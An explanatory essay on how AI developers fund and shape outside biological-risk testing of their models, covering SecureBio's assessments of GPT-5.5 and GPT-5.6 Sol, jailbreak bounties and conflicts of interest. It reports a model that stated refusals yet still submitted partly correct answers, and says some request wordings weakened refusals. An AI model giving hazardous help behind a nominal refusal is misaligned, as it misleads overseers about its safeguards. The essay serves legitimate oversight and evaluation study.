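# AI Developers as Funders of Work on Biological Risk

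## What is biological risk work, and who has paid for it?

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and respond to harmful biological events, especially deliberate ones such as the release of an engineered virus. Governments have long paid for most of it, and a small number of foundations for much of the rest. Over the past few years they have been joined by AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies, and foundations whose wealth comes from them, now pay outside experts to test AI models for biological dangers. They also fund defences that would be useful in any pandemic, whether or not AI helped start it.

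### How an AI model could help someone make a pathogen

Much of the information an attacker would need is already public. The hard part is finding it, fitting it together and getting the laboratory work to succeed, and a capable model could plausibly help with all three. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model lets a novice find and interpret relevant material faster than they could with internet searches, and it can help work out why a procedure failed. It can also supply some "tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that people usually pick up only in the laboratory.

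The best-known measurement comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical problems in virus research. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts who took it. Models have since improved a good deal. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, recently tested OpenAI's newest flagship model with its biological filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the model's score on the same test at about 61%, compared with 21.6% for the experts.

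It is far less clear how much this matters outside a test. Even with a model that answers questions well, an attacker must still buy equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out delicate procedures by hand, and some experts think those barriers remain serious for novices. People also disagree about who gains most: beginners who could not otherwise start, or trained people who could already do much of the work and would now do it faster.

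Specialised models trained on biological data raise a somewhat different worry, because some of them can design new proteins or viral genomes. One survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report* found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Using these tools used to require expertise, but general-purpose AI agents can now operate some of them for a user.

Some of the most concrete evidence on attempted misuse comes from an AI developer. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its models in ways that could have supported biological weapons development. Two involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance a pathogen to study it. Anthropic concluded that researchers tied to hostile states routinely get around its access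 controls, but it did not see the cases as a sign of an imminent attack. It also acknowledged that intent is hard to judge, because the same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon.

### What the work consists of

Testing AI models is the part of biological risk work most closely tied to AI. The rest would be worth doing even if chatbots didn't exist, though better models make it more urgent.

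DNA screening is one example of biological risk work. Ordering synthetic DNA is probably the easiest way to make a modified pathogen, since the buyer never has to handle infectious source material. To reduce this risk, manufacturers can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is before shipping it.

Early detection is for cases where prevention has failed. Ordinary disease surveillance looks for pathogens on a list, and an attacker could engineer one that matches nothing on it. Metagenomic sequencing avoids this problem by reading whatever genetic material is in a sample, such as sewage, so no one has to choose in advance what to look for. But the sequencing consumables are expensive, and a warning is only useful if it arrives while there is still time to act.

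Another kind of work is physical protection, which includes respirators, air filters and far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms. All of these can be used without knowing which pathogen is in the air, which is a large advantage over vaccines. Most of the remaining work is on policy, such as campaigning for laws that would require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders.

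### How outsiders test a model

An *assessor* is an outside organisation that tests a developer's model and reports on it. Most of its work consists of *evaluations*, which are structured tests of what a model can do or refuses to do. BioTIER, which SecureBio describes in *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), tests refusals with 542 prompts that range from topics SecureBio thinks models should restrict to ordinary biology that everyone should be able to ask about. A model can do badly by answering the dangerous prompts or by refusing the harmless ones.

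In *red-teaming*, experts probe a model for dangerous abilities or weak protections without a fixed list of questions. SecureBio's virologists did something similar with GPT-6.2 Astra, manually examining its knowledge and how readily it answered high-risk questions.

An *uplift study* tests more directly whether people do better with a model than without one. Researchers give two groups the same task, allowing one to use an AI model and the other, for example, only the internet. The task is nearly always a harmless stand-in, such as culturing a low-risk bacterium, because a realistic one could break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. The substitution makes the results harder to interpret.

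*Safeguards* are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers block others. The distinction matters to an assessor because if a user gets past the classifiers, only the model's own refusals remain.

To examine such layers one at a time, an assessor needs versions of the model that the public never sees. Only the developer can provide these, so a *pre-release assessment*, an outside test before public launch, requires the developer's consent, whoever pays for it. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November. One of the variants that SecureBio tested had no biological safeguards.

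The money usually takes one of two forms. A *contract* pays for a defined service. Open Philanthropy, for many years the best-known private donor in this area of biosecurity, once recommended a $30,000 contract with Synonym Bio for a study of the economics of making food by gas fermentation. A *grant* is money given for a charitable purpose. In November 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $4 million over three years for SecureBio. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — General Support* records this as general support, so SecureBio could decide how to spend it. A restricted grant may be spent only on a named project.

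### The nonprofits

SecureBio grew out of the ideas of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for his work on gene drives, who became worried about how easily a few people might one day start a pandemic. Its Detection division, formerly the Nucleic Acid Observatory, sequences wastewater and nasal swabs to look for new pathogens. Its AI division builds evaluations and assesses developers' models. SecureBio also helped to start SecureDNA, a free screening service for DNA orders that is now an independent Swiss foundation. SecureBio used to work on protective equipment and far-UVC light as well, but now lists no active projects in those areas.

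The AI division's funding was precarious at the start. SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio* records a January 2024 conversation in which two SecureBio managers, speaking to a donor advisory group, put the cost of the AI work at $700,000 per six months. SecureBio was paying for it out of core funds that would last until March or April of that year, and expected to slow the work down after that. The managers had good reason to stress the need, since they were speaking to people who advise donors. Still, the notes suggest that traditional philanthropic funders had not settled who would pay for model testing even before the departures of 2025.

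The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is an older organisation whose biological programme works mainly on policy and international norms. Its *AIxBio Global Forum* brings together governments, companies, scientists and funders to agree on ways to reduce the risks of combining AI with biology. NTI's other projects include strengthening the norm against biological weapons and improving epidemic preparedness in Africa.

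Blueprint Biosecurity focuses on stopping disease transmission. It develops and promotes protective equipment and two ways of disinfecting air, far-UVC light and glycol vapours. It has a separate arm for policy advocacy.

Sentinel Bio mostly gives grants rather than receiving them. It describes itself as an independent nonprofit for research and philanthropic grantmaking. In June 2024 it was one of the first three signatories of the Bio Funders Compact, an NTI project that NTI says is meant to make research funders take biosecurity into account. It has no connection with Sentinel, an African outbreak-detection network.

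### The traditional payers

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of the money it directs comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It started working on biosecurity five years before COVID-19, and Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* reports more than 140 grants totaling over $260 million since that work began.

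One donor of that size can account for most of the funding available to a small nonprofit. Besides the $4 million for general support, Open Philanthropy's published list includes $3.43 million for SecureBio's Nucleic Acid Observatory and an earlier $570,000 for a pathogen early warning project. According to the Nucleic Acid Observatory (2025), $3.03 million of the $3.43 million was for scaling up wastewater sequencing, $350,000 was for improving methods and exploring other ways to detect pathogens, and $50,000 was a reserve in case the data turned up something alarming. Blueprint Biosecurity received $50,000 in 2023 and $900,000 in October 2024. The Council on Strategic Risks and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two policy organisations, each received more than $5 million.

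So the field already depended on a single funder before AI companies arrived. Coefficient Giving has acknowledged this problem in the neighbouring field of AI safety, where many of its leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. Smaller organisations have broadened the funding for biological risk work a little. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, was recommending SecureBio to its donors by early 2024.

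Governments spend far more. BARDA, the US agency that supports the development of vaccines and drugs against pandemics and biological attacks, has a budget of about $1 billion a year. But it funds medical products, so an organisation that writes virology questions for chatbots is an unlikely recipient.

### Who left, and who stayed

The field's first big loss of funding came in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on the exchange's fortune, had launched only that February. According to Fortune (2022), it planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, possibly as much as $1 billion, and had awarded $160 million across all its causes by 1 September. One recipient was HelixNano, a startup awarded $10 million for vaccine work. After the collapse, the fund's staff resigned and many promised payments never arrived. Open Philanthropy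 then invited grantees who had lost funding to apply to it, and named biosecurity among the eligible fields. It extended the offer to people who had received their money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. I assume this rescued some grantees, but it also left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

The second loss was public money. In March 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut $11 billion in pandemic-era grants to state and local agencies, saying the pandemic was over. San Diego County lost $40 million it had expected, and in April a programme there that tracked COVID-19 variants in wastewater announced that it had lost its funding (inewsource, 2025). On 1 April thousands of the department's employees learned that they would lose their jobs, including people at every stage of infectious disease work, according to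 Science News' *How U.S. public health cuts could raise risks of infectious diseases*. *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025) put the reduction at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention at a quarter of its workforce.

The administration also cancelled $766 million in contracts for mRNA vaccines against potential pandemic flu viruses. KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* quotes former officials who called this a blow to national defence, while a department spokesman said further investment was not "scientifically or ethically justifiable". The *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* from ASPR, the federal preparedness office, proposes cutting BARDA's budget from $1.05 billion to about $654 million.

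These cuts fell on vaccines, laboratories and disease surveillance, so they affect detection and response much more than the testing of AI models. They are also much larger than anything a private donor gives, and even after the proposed cut, BARDA alone would outspend the private donors described above.

Cases of established foundations leaving biosecurity altogether are harder to document. Coefficient Giving has stayed and expects to direct more than $100 million to the field in 2026, but its priorities have changed. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in May 2026, places metagenomic early warning and far-UVC outside its core interests and warns applicants that it is much less likely to fund them, though it had supported both before. An open call does not cover everything a foundation does, and existing grantees may have other ways to get funding, but a nonprofit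 that sequences wastewater would have reason to look for a second donor. Some new independent money has also appeared. The Associated Press' *MacArthur Foundation Awards $100M to Pandemic Prevention Group* (2025) reported a $100 million award to Sentinel, the African network.

### The difficulty with the new payers

SecureBio's Detection division did find another donor, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that holds about a quarter of OpenAI's shares. The foundation has granted it $17.2 million, which SecureBio may spend only on detection. SecureBio also has an AI division, which assesses OpenAI's models. For some assessments, SecureBio asks the company whose model it is assessing to cover the costs, and for others it takes no money. It does not accept funding that depends on the results.

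A developer that pays for an assessment of its own model has a stake in the findings, because an unwelcome one may mean more work on safeguards, a later release or bad publicity. Open Philanthropy could be a demanding or fickle donor, but it had no model to launch. The developer also decides who sees the model early. An assessor that loses a foundation's grant can look for another foundation, but one that falls out with a developer may lose both its fee and its access to the unreleased model, which no other donor can supply.

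## What do AI developers buy when they pay for biological testing?

Developers buy several kinds of work from outside biologists, not only tests, and SecureBio sells most of them. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount that year. The team assessed unreleased models and licensed its benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) to several developers. It also had specialists take the same tests as the models, checked the quality of evaluations, and supplied data for removing dangerous biology from models' training material.

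The team also received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving and several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association. In February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission had chosen a consortium that includes SecureBio, led by the nonprofit FAR.AI, to monitor whether AI widens access to biological and other weapons. SecureBio already had a contract with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. Government customers are valuable to an assessor because they want much the same work as developers but have no model to launch. Mueller and Donoughe give no amounts, so readers can't tell what share of the team's income comes from developers.

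### Assessments, licences and baselines

The most visible product is the pre-release assessment. The assessor gives its findings to the developer, which usually summarises them in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model to describe its tests. SecureBio often also publishes its own report.

The testing is fast. SecureBio, for instance, had about a week with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard that two SecureBio employees helped to write, warns that developers' commercial schedules often put evaluators under intense time pressure, which makes errors and misjudgments more likely.

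A developer that buys a licence gets the test itself. The Virology Capabilities Test is SecureBio's best-known benchmark, but Mueller and Donoughe also list several that are not public, including one on molecular biology and one on human pathogens. Two newer benchmarks test whether an AI agent can complete parts of a real research workflow, such as using protein design software. Private questions are worth paying for because a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

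That advantage disappears if the developer trains on the questions, so SecureBio forbids this. To check for it, SecureBio keeps some tasks that nobody outside the organisation sees and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it withholds the answers and reports only summary statistics, so the developer can't work on the particular questions its model got wrong.

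A developer that runs a test itself also decides how to run it, which can change the result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes an update to its version of the Virology Capabilities Test that reversed the order of two models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 under the old version, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 under the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, which seems fair because both models far outscore the experts on either version. Small differences between models on this test probably deserve little weight.

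The developer usually writes up the result as well. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with the STREAM standard and found that companies reported even the same SecureBio test differently. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. These reports are from 2025, and later ones may be better.

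Buyers also decide when to stop using a test. Anthropic plans to retire a SecureBio benchmark that tests whether models can evade DNA screening, because it doubts that a high score means the designs would work biologically. The automatic grading can pass designs that would fail in a laboratory and reject some that might succeed. That is a good reason to drop a test, but an outsider would want to be able to check such a decision.

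An expert baseline is the score specialists get on the same questions as the model. Without one, a developer can't tell whether a model's score of 40% is alarming or trivial. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), 19 scientists with PhDs provided the baseline for one test of laboratory protocols, and 12 for another. For the second test, OpenAI uses the experts' 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold for its models. With only 12 experts, two or three of them largely determine that threshold, so it matters a lot who recruits the experts and how hard the experts try.

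Anthropic has a larger human baseline from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Dyno has given the same RNA design task to 57 people since 2018. Anthropic describes them as coming from the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology and calls them "candidates", so Dyno may well have designed the task for hiring. Dyno's sequences are unpublished. Dyno graded the models' answers with the same rubric it used for people, and Mythos 5.1 matched the top human performers.

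### Paying for experts' time

Red-teaming is the oldest part of this market. In 2023 Gryphon Scientific, an American biosecurity consultancy, red-teamed Anthropic's models. Gryphon also helped OpenAI write multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge. OpenAI was still using them to test GPT-5.5 and has never published them. Deloitte bought Gryphon's business in 2024.

By 2026 the suppliers were a mixed group. Anthropic credits SecureBio, Deloitte and the scientific contractor Signature Science with helping to develop two long virology tasks for AI agents. Another consultancy, Frontier Design Group, ran an exercise with human participants. A firm like Deloitte depends less on a biology contract than a small nonprofit does, but it may hope to sell the same client many other services, so it isn't obvious that its judgment is any more independent.

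The Frontier Design Group exercise shows fairly clearly what a developer gets for its money. Five biologists with PhDs, two of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, were each paired with an expert in using language models. Each team had 16 hours to produce a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent graders scored the specialists' plans only slightly higher and could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the model had largely closed the gap in expertise, and Anthropic agreed.

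That result is striking, but five teams is a small sample. The task was also defensive, so the result is only indirect evidence about attackers. Other experts tried to use Mythos 5.1 for harmful purposes under controlled conditions and rated its help on a scale from 0 (no more than a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model would save an expert meaningful time. Anthropic does not report how many hours they spent in total.

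OpenAI buys similar work. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on two models, using versions that answer any request. They judged how much the model would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. OpenAI also asks outsiders to review its methods when repeating an experiment would be too expensive. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and invited reviewers to criticise how it had done so. It then published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Reviewers can catch a badly designed test, but they work from the evidence that the developer gives them.

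Uplift studies take the most effort, and the developer decides when one is worthwhile. Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, reasoning that the result is unlikely to change its risk assessment.

### Selling safeguards and grading them

SecureBio's data filtering work creates a different conflict of interest. Mueller and Donoughe report that the team delivered training datasets and lists of dangerous biological topics that were used directly in designing several unnamed frontier models. Developers use such lists to remove material from training data so that a model never learns some of the dangerous knowledge.

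An assessor that supplied part of a model's safeguards has a conflict of interest when it grades the model, because a bad result would reflect badly on its own work. Having someone else pay the grading fee, or having the assessor work for free, would remove only the conflict created by the fee.

In this case, filtering and testing are closely related jobs. Filtering is meant to reduce a model's dangerous knowledge, and the obvious way to check whether it worked is to give the model a hard virology test. SecureBio helped write the best-known one.

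Tests could also mislead without anyone being biased. If the same team decides which topics to filter out of the training data and which to test, any danger it overlooks will stay in the data and go untested, so the model will look safer than it is. Financial incentives can also favour alarming results, because a supplier of safeguards may find more customers when its tests make models look dangerous.

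SecureBio could still reasonably accept the work. Few people know enough about both biology and AI to do either job, and it would be strange to leave dangerous material in a model just to keep a later assessment free of this conflict. SecureBio also says it discloses conflicts of interest other than funding when they are relevant to an assessment. Here, it could usefully disclose whether its data had helped to filter the model it was testing. If so, readers could give more weight to another assessor's results on that model.

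### Bounties

A bounty is a public or semi-public offer to pay anyone who can break a model's safeguards. The usual target is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

OpenAI says that payment for an assessment never depends on the results. With a bounty, however, testers earn money only for results that are bad for the developer, which makes bounties a good way to find faults.

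Bounties are also cheap. An early Anthropic programme offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and gave participants access to unreleased safeguards. In a two-month test of a prototype filter, Anthropic estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In February 2025 it held a week-long challenge with HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part in more than 300,000 chats and that four teams shared $55,000. That averages about $160 per researcher, far less than any consultancy would charge, and most participants got nothing.

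OpenAI's prizes have been larger. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. The GPT-5.5 bounty kept the top prize at $25,000 but used five questions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), it covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000. OpenAI may have raised the prize because jailbreaks had become harder to find, or because it wanted more people to look.

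Bounties provide limited public evidence. Participants in OpenAI's programme must apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. If someone wins, the public may depend on OpenAI to hear about it. If nobody wins, it could be because the safeguards are strong or because few skilled people tried. A bounty also tests only whether someone can get past the safeguards, so it provides little evidence of how much harm the model could do after that.

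### Prices and the right to publish

Hardly any prices are public apart from bounties. OpenAI, Anthropic and SecureBio give no figures for assessments, licences, baselines or filtering datasets in the documents that describe this work. One likely reason is that the terms are confidential, as they are under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025. The closest available figure is from early 2024, when SecureBio's managers said that its AI work was costing $700,000 every six months. The team has grown a great deal since then.

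Suppliers set their prices differently. SecureBio asks for no more than its costs, while Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks for the full market rate. Apollo also refuses other grants and investments from the organisations whose models it evaluates, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*. An assessor that charges only its costs has less profit to protect, but one that charges the market rate can build up reserves and afford to lose a client. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline.

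Under one of the contract excerpts, the assessor may use its work for research and academic publication, but not commercially, and must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Confidential information includes the assessor's own work product and all outputs from a model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. Another, less restrictive excerpt ends most confidentiality obligations after two years and exempts non-commercial research on models that are already public.

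OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause is not limited to those grounds. As worded, it could allow OpenAI to refuse approval for other reasons. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information before it publishes a report, but does not let them hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding.

These two positions are hard to reconcile as written, but the excerpts are only illustrative, and SecureBio may have negotiated different wording. In practice, SecureBio has published criticism of an OpenAI model, and Apollo Research and METR, another nonprofit assessor, have published their own reports after OpenAI reviewed them. So the approval clause does not stop all independent publication. Outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI ever refused to approve a report, or whether an assessor softened one because it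 expected trouble.

### Access as leverage

A developer that controls early access to its model has influence over an assessor even when it pays no fee. The Frontier Model Forum, describing its members' practices in 2025, says that developers choose when to engage outside assessors, and in how much depth, based on what they expect to be most informative. It also advises giving assessors only the information they need, to protect trade secrets and security. Some restriction on access is reasonable, since a model without biological safeguards would be dangerous if misused.

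The developer decides how much access assessors get. By default, OpenAI gives them models that are ready for release or close to it. When it thinks a test requires more, it may provide a version that refuses nothing or let the assessor read the model's reasoning. SecureBio asks for versions without safeguards and promises to say publicly if its access was inadequate.

An assessor who embarrasses a developer may not be invited back. The developer could choose someone else for the next model without breaking a contract or making a threat, and there would be plenty of innocent explanations. The assessor could still test that model after launch, but only with the public safeguards in place and too late to influence the release. An assessor who knows this might word its findings more carefully without anyone asking it to.

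Refusing the fee does not solve this problem. CAISI, which is part of the US government and doesn't need a developer's money, also tested GPT-5.5 before release. It still worked with a model OpenAI had agreed to share, a version that refused fewer biological requests.

Assessors also have some leverage. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do this work well, so a developer that dropped one would have trouble finding a replacement. Mueller and Donoughe say that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's tests in their model reports or risk frameworks, so people might notice and ask questions if one of these developers suddenly stopped. With that many customers, SecureBio could probably survive losing one. Anthropic also uses outside evaluators as part of the framework it created to comply with Californian and European rules, which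 gives it a reason to keep hiring someone, though it can still choose whom.

Developers also have views on how assessors should test. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* asked assessors of its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, and said that OpenAI was giving them specific advice on getting the best performance out of its models. Most of the advice would make the models look more dangerous, which counts against reading it as interference. One of the playbook's examples is a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Raising the test's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the highest budget.

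OpenAI adds that a test of safeguards can exaggerate a problem if the tester has an unrealistically large budget. That is true, but it is also a convenient argument for a company whose safeguards have just failed. The developer often partly controls the budget too, because some assessors receive free credits instead of cash or in addition to it. If the credits run out while performance is still improving, the assessor will underestimate what the model can do.

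## What happens when an assessor finds fault with a paying company's model?

In April 2026 SecureBio found faults in GPT-5.5 and published them, although OpenAI was covering the costs of the assessment. SecureBio's Detection division was also waiting for a decision on a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI's money made SecureBio reluctant to criticize the company, that reluctance would probably have shown here. OpenAI wrote its own account of the assessment in the model's system card, so anyone can compare the two accounts.

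### What SecureBio found in GPT-5.5

From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during development. For that week OpenAI turned off the filter that normally blocks dangerous biological requests. The model was still trained to refuse such requests, so SecureBio could see how well that training worked without the filter.

The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, making it the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken the test. It scored 56.2% on a similar test of molecular biology methods and 64.7% on one about a few especially worrying human pathogens. On World Class Bio, a set of 96 questions about things only a handful of specialists know, it scored 53.2%. Experts often answered only some of the questions, so the comparison with them is rough. The only expert the model did not outscore on World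 Class Bio had answered just two questions.

High scores like these probably caused OpenAI little trouble. It had already put GPT-5.4 in the "High" risk category for biology and did the same with GPT-5.5, so that category's safeguards applied anyway.

The awkward finding was that the model refused many tasks but often gave part of the answer anyway. SecureBio had given it two sets of tasks to carry out as an agent, one on DNA design and laboratory automation and the other on protein design. On one DNA task, the model fully or partly refused 23% of the time, and even then it usually submitted something partly correct. On one protein design task, it stated a refusal in every run and still earned points.

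Anyone who only counts refusals would wrongly record this kind of refusal as a safe response. It also complicates the capability scores, because SecureBio's corrected scores for protein design leave out every run in which the model stated a refusal, even those in which it then solved part of the task. In normal use, OpenAI's filter might have caught some of the leaked answers, so the finding applies to only one layer of protection.

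Three SecureBio scientists with PhDs also questioned the model by hand for about 22 hours in total. They found that it usually withheld practical details but still gave high-level direction. SecureBio thought such answers would give a novice limited help but might still be useful to an experienced person. Certain wordings of a request could also weaken the model's refusals.

The model's reasoning impressed the scientists. Given the samples and the aim of an unpublished study, it proposed experiments that largely matched the ones the researchers had done. It also misread a published paper and defended its mistake until an expert pointed it out.

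SecureBio did not systematically try to break GPT-5.5's safeguards, so it could not say whether they would stop a determined user. It also could not tell whether GPT-5.5 refused dangerous questions more reliably than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 did worse on BioTIER, SecureBio's refusal test, but GPT-5.4 had taken the test with its filters on.

The refusals also made it harder to measure what the model knew. Two of the experts had trouble finding the limits of its knowledge in their own areas of virology because it kept declining to answer. SecureBio's report doesn't mention any access to a version with fewer refusals, like the one CAISI had.

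SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan sophisticated work "remains a critical biosecurity consideration".

### How OpenAI retold it

OpenAI repeated that conclusion almost word for word in its system card, published on 23 April. It also reported that the model had outscored the experts and that SecureBio had not tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks. If OpenAI had wanted to hide the assessment, it would probably have left out at least one of these points.

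OpenAI's account of the safeguards is less faithful. SecureBio wrote that the model's way of redirecting risky questions was consistent with earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-5.4. OpenAI wrote that the checkpoints had stronger guardrails than its previous leading model. OpenAI made this claim in a paragraph reporting SecureBio's conclusions, so most readers would attribute it to SecureBio, but SecureBio's published report offers little support for it.

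There may be an innocent explanation. Much of OpenAI's wording is nearly identical to SecureBio's summary, so OpenAI was probably working from text that SecureBio had supplied, and SecureBio could have changed its mind between a draft and the final version. Even so, someone who read only the system card would get a more favorable view of the safeguards than SecureBio's report justifies.

OpenAI also left out two of the criticisms. The first, that the wording of a request could weaken refusals, appeared in SecureBio's summary right after sentences that OpenAI kept. The second was that refusals sometimes contained useful answers.

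SecureBio is partly responsible for the second omission, because its own summary doesn't mention the leaking refusals either. They appear only in the detailed results, so an OpenAI employee condensing the summary could easily have missed them. They were arguably SecureBio's most useful finding that week, so it is odd that a reader has to look for them. Outsiders can't tell whether SecureBio was being careful with a client or thought other results mattered more.

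### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI invited SecureBio back for its next flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. This time SecureBio also got a "railfree" version, with the filters off and no trained refusals. About two months after its critical assessment, SecureBio had better access than before. This is evidence against the fear that developers punish assessors who embarrass them, though only from one case.

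According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model set new records on three of four knowledge tests. The railfree version also set a record on a task that tests whether an agent can get past DNA screening, although its approach would be inconvenient for an attacker. The version intended for release refused that task outright. SecureBio's experts thought the model gave specialists meaningful help with dual-use work, meaning research that could serve good or harmful ends. With the filters off, its answers occasionally included potentially hazardous information.

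After the limited release, SecureBio ran BioTIER on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of the safe ones.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers 52 models from ten developers. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%, and no model that anyone can download refused even half. GPT-5.6 Sol was far from the worst, but it was well behind the leaders despite OpenAI's resources. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless questions, so OpenAI probably had room to refuse more without frustrating many biologists.

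The 66% is hard to interpret because SecureBio's summary doesn't make clear which prompts count as "high-risk". BioTIER has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks models should refuse for everyone, and 149 on dual-use research, which it thinks verified researchers should be able to discuss. If "high-risk" covers both groups, a model that refused everything in the first and answered everything in the second would score about 63%. That might be acceptable for a model available only to trusted organisations, but the same score could also mean that a model answered dozens of questions that nobody should get help with.

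The figure also reflects only the time of testing. While SecureBio was finishing its BioTIER paper, refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% after Google added filters, and GPT-5.5 Pro's score fell. A refusal rate may overstate how much a model withholds, because some GPT-5.5 refusals contained useful answers. SecureBio says it plans to start scoring the quality of responses as well.

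OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, gives a full account of what SecureBio found the model could do, including the record on the DNA screening task. It also reports SecureBio's conclusion that the model could provide "substantial uplift to some actors", which is if anything stronger than the wording of SecureBio's own summary. The section on SecureBio's work does not mention the 66% figure or the hazardous information found in manual testing.

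OpenAI may have had a good reason to leave out the 66%. SecureBio ran the refusal test after 26 June, which may have been too late for the card, and the card's section is about capabilities. But OpenAI opens the same card by calling the safeguards for this launch its "most robust yet". That could be true if OpenAI means resistance to people trying to break them. BioTIER is a simpler test of whether the model declines when someone just asks. Readers would have been better off if the card had included that result too.

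In both system cards, OpenAI was frank about its model's capabilities but selective in reporting how well the model refused. Two cards are too few to establish a habit, but OpenAI would have an obvious motive, because an alarming capability score also makes the product look powerful, while a poor refusal score suggests only that the safeguards need work.

The GPT-5.6 card also suggests that the April assessment may have underestimated GPT-5.5. It gives SecureBio's score for GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio as 59.7%, compared with 53.2% for the checkpoint. The released model may have been better than the checkpoint, or SecureBio may have changed its settings or how it treated refusals. Either way, the score from SecureBio's one-week test was probably too low for the finished product.

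### How much the two reports prove

SecureBio's reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that it can publicly criticise an OpenAI model, at least once while OpenAI was paying, and still be invited back. But the reports can't rule out that SecureBio softened some of its criticism. To rule that out, an outsider would need to see the drafts or know what a team with nothing at stake would have written about the same results.

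An assessor can soften its wording much more easily than its scores. SecureBio gives the same knowledge tests to many models, and OpenAI runs some of SecureBio's virology questions itself, so a doctored score would risk being noticed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% when OpenAI ran its set of virology questions, and 53.5% when SecureBio ran the Virology Capabilities Test. But calling GPT-5.5's refusals "relatively robust", as SecureBio did, is a matter of judgement, and so is deciding what goes in the summary. If money or access did influence SecureBio, I would expect to find it in those judgements.

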